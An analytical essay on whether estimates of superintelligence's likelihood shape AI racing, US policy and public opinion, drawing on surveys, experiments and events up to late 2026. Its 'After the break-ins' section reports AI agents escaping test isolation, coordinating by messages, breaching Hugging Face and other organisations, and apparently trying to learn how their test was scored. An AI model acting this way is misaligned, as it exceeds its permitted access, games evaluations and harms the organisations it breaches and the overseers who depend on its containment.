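The founding of the main laboratories lends this some support. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he named AI his number one risk for the century. In early 2015 Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Altman later said that Yudkowsky, who had spent years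 warning about superintelligence, was critical to the decision to found it. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff, several of them concerned about safety, left to found Anthropic, which became another leading competitor.

Safety research has also made AI more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a step towards controlling more advanced systems. OpenAI later used this method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

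Belief in superintelligence seems to have brought the AI race forward, but nobody knows whether by one year or ten, because we can't observe what would have happened without these warnings. Google had its own large AI group before it bought DeepMind in 2014, and somebody would probably have scaled up language models eventually.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talk of a race is dangerous. If leaders describe AI as a contest that one side will win, they make rivals less willing to talk to one another and leave less room to discuss what AI is for. An actual race would give developers a reason to skimp on safety. They recommend describing AI as a shared project for the common good. A government can do this and still take superintelligence seriously.

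An invented example shows why the probability alone doesn't determine how hard a company races. Suppose a company that skips safety tests loses 20 units to ordinary accidents but raises its chance of building superintelligence first by 10 percentage points, if anyone builds it at all. Being first is worth 1,000 units. Skipping the tests is worth 100 units if superintelligence arrives, so the company skips them if it puts the probability of arrival above 20%. So far in the example, believing that superintelligence is more likely makes the company more reckless.

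The company might also think that skipping the tests adds 1 percentage point to the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, which it values at a loss of 4,000 units. This expected loss of 40 units reduces the benefit of skipping the tests from 100 units to 60, so the company skips them only if it thinks the probability that superintelligence arrives is above 33%. If skipping them adds 3 percentage points, the expected loss is 120 units, which is more than the benefit, so the company keeps the tests however sure it is that superintelligence is coming.

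Companies have more reason to race if they believe superintelligence would bring great rewards, and less if they believe it would be dangerous. Talk of a race makes the danger less of a deterrent, because a company that expects a careless rival to win anyway will think its own caution prevents very little. This may explain why people as worried as Altman was in 2015 decided to compete.

Field's results are consistent with this. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, with a mean of 3.4 out of 5. Those who never wanted anyone to build it mostly disagreed, with a mean of 1.8. Convincing people who want AGI soon that superintelligence is unlikely might slow them down, but so might convincing them that it would be hard to control, and that wouldn't discourage anyone from working on safety.

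People can also race without thinking about superintelligence. In the early 1980s Japan announced its Fifth Generation Project, an effort to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems, led a successful campaign to present it as a major economic threat to the United States. In response, the US government sponsored an industrial consortium, and Britain and Europe launched their own programmes. They were competing for computer sales and national prestige, which are still reasons to compete today.

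Disbelief would do even less to slow the race now that AI makes money. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have large revenues from customers who mostly want help with programming, writing and office work. An investor who thought superintelligence was impossible could still invest in all three, and would have no reason to ask how they planned to control superintelligence.

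## Do low estimates change what governments do?

Officials and companies often have reasons unrelated to the evidence for saying that superintelligence is likely or unlikely. An official who opposes regulation might say it is unlikely because she believes that, or because saying so helps her argument. In the second case, she gives a low estimate because she already opposes regulation, so the estimate can't explain her opposition.

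### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) examines whether people could exploit doubts about superintelligence in this way. He distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand the subject better, from politicised scepticism, which is doubt voiced publicly for some other purpose. A statement can have both aims, and a politicised doubt may still be correct.

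His main precedent is the tobacco industry. When evidence began to link smoking with cancer in the 1950s, cigarette companies told officials and the public, rather than scientists, that the science was unresolved and that regulation should therefore wait. Other industries later used the same strategy against rules on acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. The strategy is easy because companies only have to persuade people that experts still disagree, not prove that a product is safe.

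Baum names two motives for doing this with superintelligence. A company might want to protect its profits from regulation, and AI researchers might want to protect their field's reputation and funding. Researchers who remember the Lighthill report and the slumps that followed earlier promises have reason to play down grand predictions. A company can accept that superintelligence is possible and cast doubt only on the danger, or only on the safety of its rivals' systems, whereas a researcher who fears another slump has more reason to deny that superintelligence is possible at all.

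In 2018 he found only hints of either. Some researchers seemed to be protecting their field. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company had voiced doubts about superintelligence, but the evidence that Zuckerberg had a commercial motive was one observer's conjecture. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns. Personal attacks were rare, and Oren Etzioni apologised for publishing a quotation that compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump.

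Baum nevertheless expected such a campaign to work very well if anyone tried it. The people who know most about the technology are the ones building it, as if tobacco growers had led cancer research. Several of the companies developing the technology also run the platforms where people get their news. Scientists can show in a simple laboratory experiment how greenhouse gases trap heat, but they have no comparable experiment for superintelligence.

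That last difference also weakens the comparison with tobacco. The cigarette companies were disputing a large body of medical evidence, whereas people who doubt superintelligence are disputing forecasts. A financial interest in doubt is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith here than it was for tobacco. Companies could also profit from the opposite view. Baum noted that a company could express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

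### Belief as a political tool

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, that predictions of inevitable superintelligence serve the people who build it. If governments believe that a dangerous machine is coming whatever anyone does, a company can present itself as the only one able to handle it safely. It can then ask for huge investment, light regulation and control over the important decisions. He thinks the usual forecast of AGI in five to twenty years suits such companies well, because it is near enough to attract money but too far away for anyone to have to answer for it yet.

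He argues that officials meanwhile neglect harms that AI already causes, such as software that sets warehouse workers' pace and fires those who fall behind. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the AI race's supposed momentum gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands".

O'Sullivan's strongest example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal power to remove him, but most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. This is good evidence that commercial interests can override a company's stated mission, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the company's forecasts are wrong.

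His examples from government are less convincing. He cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI as a sign that political attention has shifted to speculative future systems. But the order required companies to share technical information about their largest models with the government, which a company seeking light regulation would not want. Trump also revoked the order in January 2025, almost eleven months before the essay appeared.

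Social pressure can also distort the beliefs people express. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy meetings where people who question AGI first apologise for sounding like sceptics. Salvaggio thinks participants treat doubt as political and belief as neutral, and that this makes policy worse by encouraging trust in fragile systems. This is one person's account, and he attended the meetings as a sceptic. If it is typical, an official who calls AGI imminent at such a meeting may be no more sincere than one who dismisses it in front of investors.

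### What American officials said after GPT-5

The United States is an unusually good case for comparing what officials say about AGI with what the government does, because senior officials publicly dismissed AGI in August 2025 and the government kept making decisions about AI for more than a year afterwards.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users were disappointed. That weekend David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar test scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, so no single system was improving itself too fast for the others to catch up. He added that models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass unemployment "as overhyped as AGI itself".

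His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further in a post, calling the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, 2025).

Close competition is a fair reason to doubt that one company will suddenly leave the others behind, but it is weak evidence that AGI is distant, since several companies could reach it within months of one another. In the summer of 2025, even the *AI 2027* scenario put superintelligence two years away, so both sides should have expected a quiet summer. Mowshowitz compares Krishnan's claim to dismissing, in 1911, a 1906 warning about a growing risk of war between the great powers because there had been no war.

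GPT-5 was still some evidence. Suppose an official had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years. She thinks a disappointing launch had a 40% chance of happening if AGI was that close and an 80% chance if it wasn't. Her new estimate is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.72 ≈ 11%

The launch should almost halve her estimate. To lower it to 1%, she would have to think such a launch was about 25 times as likely if AGI was further away. That would be hard to defend, because companies release mediocre products for many reasons. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run and did not make it as large as it could have.

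The officials also left "imminent" undefined. Mowshowitz would have accepted Krishnan's claim if the word meant within six months or perhaps a year. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, responded to GPT-5 with a newspaper essay about the end of a "fever dream", but his own estimate put AGI 8 to 15 years away. Mowshowitz considers that close enough to justify preparing at great cost. He quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks it matters little to most decisions whether the median forecast is 6 years or 15. Greenblatt thinks it would matter much more if the chance of fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%.

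Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would find preparing for transformative AI less urgent. Some anecdotes support this. In *GPT-5*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that Washington was rapidly deciding AGI was no longer a worry. He also quoted a policy specialist whose acquaintances, many of whom barely used AI, kept asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

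But Trump had replaced Biden's order with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI in January, more than six months before the disappointing launch, so the launch can't have caused that decision. At most it supplied a new argument for continuing the policy, much as Lighthill gave British officials reasons for cuts they already favoured. Sacks's background as a technology investor and his political programme both favoured light regulation, although his firm had moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI. He may also have sincerely doubted AGI for years and opposed regulation partly for that reason.

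### What the government did next

If low estimates drove American policy, planning for AGI should have faded after August 2025. In Congress it didn't. A bill in the US Congress (2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced a week before GPT-5 came out, would have required the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains a very similar requirement with the same deadline. Its name is vaguer, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", but its duties still refer to AGI. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the committee has to:

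- formulate a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse forecasts, over several time horizons, of the technologies that could make AGI possible;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and develop defences against their use of it;
- plan how the Pentagon can adopt advanced AI while people keep the ability to override it.

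The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

Most lawmakers could support the steering committee on artificial general intelligence (AGI) however likely they think AGI is. The section of the act that requires it gives no probability or date for AGI's arrival and provides no money. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, points out that many of the act's other AI provisions concern existing systems. Rivalry explains the committee at least as well as belief in AGI does, since two of its six duties concern adversaries. A senator who thought AGI very unlikely might still want to know whether China was close to it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering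 committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) also stresses the duties concerning adversaries.

The drafters may have changed the name because "AGI" had become an embarrassing term after GPT-5, or because they wanted a broader one. The requirement to plan also doesn't mean the Pentagon has a plan, and the January report should show how it responded.

A low estimate could have mattered more to another decision that December, when Trump approved licences to export certain advanced AI chips. *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a Brookings commentary from February 2026, defends the decision. It argues that critics' fears depended on superintelligence being imminent, that AI progress had reached a plateau, and that strict controls might fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

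The probability matters to this argument. Suppose the chip sales earn the United States $20 billion, but cost it $1 trillion if superintelligence arrives while the chips are still useful, because they help a rival build it first. Selling is worthwhile if the chance of superintelligence arriving in that period is below 2%. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should favour the sale, even if she thinks superintelligence is 50% likely by 2070. If the rival could get most of the computing power elsewhere, so that the sale caused only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20%. Someone who takes superintelligence quite seriously can therefore be justified in favouring the sale if she doubts that controls work.

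The commentary's factual premise has held up poorly, since Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities kept rising through September 2026 at about the same rate as it had since 2024. The commentary also came from outsiders, so its reasoning isn't evidence of what persuaded Trump. Chipmakers had an obvious interest in the sales, which would explain the decision whatever anyone in the White House thought about superintelligence. Rivalry with China explains it less well, because it could be a reason to sell Chinese companies chips, in the hope of keeping them dependent on American suppliers, or to deny them the chips altogether.

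In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national AI framework that would override some state AI laws. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes the framework as covering child protection, the local effects of data centres, censorship, access to data and workforce training. Congress could address all of these subjects without taking a view on superintelligence. In June, however, Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Some members of Congress were still trying to prepare for AGI before the incidents of that summer.

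### After the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. By late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

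None of these systems had to be superintelligent to do this. Losing control of AI had been a disputed forecast, but the incidents were smaller problems that had already happened, so an official could worry about them without changing her mind about AGI.

In mid-September, Axios reported, Trump rejected guardrails for AI, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes its four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. Kanchwala explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

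On the same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The order renamed the whole field without asserting that any machine exceeds human ability, so it could easily mislead anyone looking for a change of belief. The "Super Intelligence Force" that the administration set up in October was, by its own definition, a task force on AI.

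Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported the announcement on 4 October. The White House did not publish the charter, but journalists obtained a copy, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. It may also consider a law requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the group used its first meeting to ask the president's science advisers to examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of AI models.

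Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Sacks among the outside participants. He had called AGI overhyped fourteen months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or he may still think AGI is overhyped but consider agents that break into companies worth controlling anyway. The article also quotes two Democratic members of Congress who doubted that a task force could replace enforceable safeguards.

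Most recently, administration officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should meet by then to review compliance. The companies also promised a process to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

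That promise is the clearest evidence that the incidents shaped the government's response, because it describes almost exactly what had gone wrong in July. If officials had mainly become more confident that superintelligence was coming, we might expect measures that matter only if it comes, such as limits on AI systems that design their successors. The published commitments would make sense even to someone who was sure superintelligence would never come.

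Commercial interest and rivalry with China better explain why the measures were so mild. Zuckerberg stressed at the signing that the industry needed public confidence, and a voluntary accord was an easy way to seek it while binding rules were under discussion. Trump has repeatedly said that he doesn't want regulation to hold back American companies in their race with China. But the rivalry didn't rule out all cooperation. Four days before the accord, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.

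Believing that AI is more important didn't lead to stricter rules either. According to Hindustan Times, Trump has described AI as a transformation that could be bigger than the industrial revolution, which, taken literally, means he expects transformative AI. But a leader who expects that much from a technology may be more anxious to get it first, as the AI companies were.

These explanations can't be fully separated because the causes came at about the same time. In September alone there were new disclosures about the agents, a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, and a summit with China. None of the officials gave a probability in their statements before or after the incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether their estimates changed. Nobody can observe how the same administration would have acted if GPT-5 had impressed everyone, or if the agents had stayed inside their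 tests.

### Planning without settling on a forecast

Krishnan treated one forecast as refuted and wanted people to stop being distracted by it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress might slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research. Governments have to choose policies without knowing which of these will happen.

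The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may commit to measures that turn out not to work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come before protections are in place. The report doesn't recommend how to balance these risks because it leaves policy choices to governments.

A range of forecasts can still support a decision. Suppose, for example, that a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents costs 1 unit and is worth nothing if AI progress stops, 3 units if it continues and 20 if it accelerates.

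| Official | Progress stops | Continues | Accelerates | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rapid change | 30% | 50% | 20% | 5.5 |
| Doubts it | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Considers acceleration disproved | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.9 |

The first two officials disagree about where AI is going, but both should support the law. Only the third should reject it, because he has ruled out a possibility that the doubter still gives one chance in ten. In practice, calling a possibility "disproved" can therefore change policy more than an ordinary difference in forecasts does. If the law cost 4 units, the first two officials would disagree about the law too, and a range of forecasts wouldn't settle whether to pass it.

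Of the American measures, the Pentagon's steering committee comes closest to this approach, because Congress told it to analyse several time horizons and plan for AGI without deciding whether or when it will come.

### Officials' beliefs and the policies they support

Public statements by a few advisers are a poor guide to what officials in general believe, and surveys of officials are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

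| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Want the government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who want this | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who want this | 43% | 68% |
| Expect AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Expect it to be positive | 37% | 22% |

Over the same year, officials became more worried about AI's long-term effects and more willing to regulate it. This fits the idea that beliefs about the future affect policy, but ChatGPT could have caused both changes separately by making AI a prominent political subject. The researchers say they can't rule out other influences in the same period.

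Differences between the parties suggest that officials' policy views don't simply follow from their expectations about AI. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats consistently supported more regulation. Two officials who expect the same harm may therefore disagree about whether the government should act, because they disagree about the role of government. However, the gap in support for regulation fell from 32 percentage points to 16 within a year, mainly because Republican support rose.

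People who agree about a danger may want different remedies. About 48% of the officials expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, while 76% favoured retraining. If an official became convinced that machines would soon do most work, we couldn't infer which policy she would choose.

The survey covered the effects of AI, not the likelihood of AGI or superintelligence. Of the respondents, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected it to increase misinformation, but an official can expect both and still think superintelligence absurd. Local officials have little power over defence planning or chip exports, and 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years. More than half felt too poorly informed to make such decisions. A vague impression that AI is becoming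 dangerous may matter more to such officials than any estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

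## Does the public respond to how likely or how near superintelligence is said to be?

Officials who doubt that superintelligence is coming may still prepare for it if voters want them to. Critics of low estimates assume that people will lose interest if they hear superintelligence is improbable or distant, and demand action if they hear it is near. Researchers can test this more easily on the public than on governments, because they can give different forecasts to randomly chosen groups and compare the answers.

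People's beliefs before they hear any forecast are hard to measure. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes. About 34% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. Some people must have expected the first without the second. They may have pictured a superintelligent machine that can't do manual work, or they may not have thought about how the two are connected. Respondents could only answer that each development would or wouldn't happen, so someone who gave superintelligence a 20% chance and someone who gave it no chance would probably both have said it wouldn't.

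### Changing the date

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the most direct test of how the public responds to timelines, a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast arrival date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group received no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and rated several policies.

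Nearer dates made very little difference. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group, but no keener on the policies. People's own estimates of when jobs would disappear hardly moved either. (The university's news article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't fit the abstract.)

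Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a claim that AI would replace them within two years. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the 2060 forecast raised worry more than the others did. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be nearly 6 percentage points for a yes-or-no question. If the 2060 forecast raised the share of worried people by 7 points and the 2026 forecast raised it by 5, only the first increase would be significant, even though the effects differed by just 2 points. Because of this margin of error, the experiment can't exclude a small effect of dates on policy views, though it is good evidence against a large one.

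A bigger experiment found that other kinds of message do change people's views on policy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them an invented political statement about AI and automation. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised this by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

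These two experiments aren't enough to conclude that people respond to what AI will do and ignore when it will happen. Battiston and colleagues had groups more than four times as large as Menon and Zhang's, so they could detect effects that the earlier experiment would probably have missed. Their statements also promised policies, and some readers may have liked the pessimistic statement's promise to protect workers without becoming more afraid. Their paper hasn't been peer-reviewed.

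Both experiments concerned jobs rather than extinction, and neither varied a probability. Menon and Zhang told readers that experts expected transformative AI in a particular year, but gave no probability, such as 5% or 50%, that it would arrive by then. Their result therefore doesn't show that people would ignore news that superintelligence is improbable. Someone might not care whether the forecast is 2060 or 2030 because she expects to cope either way, but worry less if she heard that superintelligence would probably never arrive.

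The public's views may also have changed since 2024. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. People who already think this might find a near date more credible than Menon and Zhang's respondents did, or they might learn less from it.

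### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics think the public already hears too much about superintelligence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If talk of extinction makes people care less about biased software or lost jobs, low estimates of the extinction risk could help by keeping attention on those harms.

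Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't quietly change the hypothesis afterwards. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

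The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about threats to humanity's existence, whatever they had read. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces these results.

The Swedish survey shows a similar pattern, though it was not an experiment. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents statistically into groups with similar answers. In one group, about 42% of the sample, roughly two-thirds or more expected each of three bad outcomes: mass unemployment, serious damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. In the largest group, about 47% of the sample, 21% expected mass unemployment, 14% serious damage to democracy and 11% uncontrollable superintelligence. So people who expect one bad outcome from AI tend to expect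 the others too. If worrying about one outcome left less attention for the others, we might have expected one group that feared superintelligence and another that feared unemployment.

These results are fairly strong evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make ordinary people indifferent to other harms. They are weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a newspaper that puts superintelligence on its front page has to leave something else off, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. James O'Sullivan complained that officials neglect present harms, which could be true even if every voter cared about both those harms and extinction. Each participant also saw only a few headlines, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

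Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read about a catastrophic risk with people who hadn't, and found that people respond to such warnings. This is compatible with Menon and Zhang's results, which also showed some extra worry when everyone who had read a forecast was compared with the control group. Neither comparison tests whether it matters how probable or how near the danger is said to be. Only Menon and Zhang's experiment addressed part of that question.

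### Worry and action

People can become more worried about superintelligence and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a set of 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

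In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The researchers think extinction is a poor theme because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to connect it with, but they didn't examine any of these explanations in the test.

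The ranking also only compares the 18 messages with each other. It doesn't measure how persuasive each one was, so the message in last place could still be very persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could lower the theme's average a lot. This happened to mental health, because people disliked a message about an AI therapist. Better writing might have improved the score for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

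They work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, and they want the public to demand regulation. They therefore have a reason to look for effective messages, but no obvious reason to rank extinction last, since they consider the risk serious. However, they were testing a conclusion they had already reached from earlier research.

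A bigger problem is that people may not act on a message they call compelling. Battiston and colleagues gave people the chance to sign a real petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The pessimistic and balanced political statements increased demand for government intervention, but Battiston and colleagues conclude that, overall, turning AI into a political issue made people less willing to sign. Even jobs, the most successful theme in the message test, may disappoint campaigners. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the risk to politics.

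Internet searches give some evidence of what interests people when no researcher is prompting them. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent experts warned of that risk in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Searching is a weak sign of political interest, and any big news story produces searches. Still, the reports of suicides seem to have interested the public in regulation more than repeated warnings of extinction did.

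Warnings about extinction can sometimes sway the public. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion and policy. They say this was because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people can take an unprecedented catastrophe seriously when something similar but smaller has already happened.

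### Supporting safeguards without expecting catastrophe

Campaigners may not need to convince anyone that a catastrophe is likely. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023. Respondents rated statements about AI from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

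| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots or AIs may be harmful to me personally | 4.39 |
| They may be harmful to people in the USA | 4.94 |
| They may be harmful to future generations | 5.07 |
| I support government regulation that slows down AI development | 4.90 |
| I support banning the development of AGI that is smarter than humans | 4.66 |
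| I support a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI | 4.64 |

The average respondent leaned slightly against the claim that AI is likely to cause extinction, but leaned towards banning the kind of AI that might cause it. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks extinction has a 10% chance should disagree that it is likely, but could still think 10% is far too high a risk to accept. A person might also want a ban because of unemployment or concentrated power.

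Bullock and colleagues combined the first four statements into one measure of perceived risk and compared it with support for regulation, adjusting for age, sex, income, politics, exposure to AI and trust in governments and companies. People whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI down and about 1 point higher on support for bans. Including perceived risk increased the share of variation in answers that their analysis explained from 28% to 46% for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for bans.

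People who see more danger in AI are considerably more willing to restrict it. But only one of the four statements concerned extinction, and we can't tell how much of the relationship was due to it. As Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, the survey also doesn't show whether seeing danger causes people to support restrictions. Someone who dislikes technology companies, for example, might agree with criticisms of AI and support restricting it because of that dislike. Among people who saw the same amount of risk, those who trusted the government more were more likely to support restrictions.

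A newer poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found broader support for safeguards. The institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Of these voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 56% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 30% wanted an off switch without being more concerned than excited.

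The published report includes no question on how likely voters think a catastrophe is, so it can't show directly whether people who consider one improbable support these measures. It is also easy to agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, since the question didn't mention what one would cost or whether anyone could build it. The poll's forced choices are more informative because they offered alternatives:

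| Choice offered to voters | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. Quoting only one of these numbers could mislead readers about whether voters want a ban. An advocacy group chose the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by such a wide margin that different wording probably wouldn't reverse the result.

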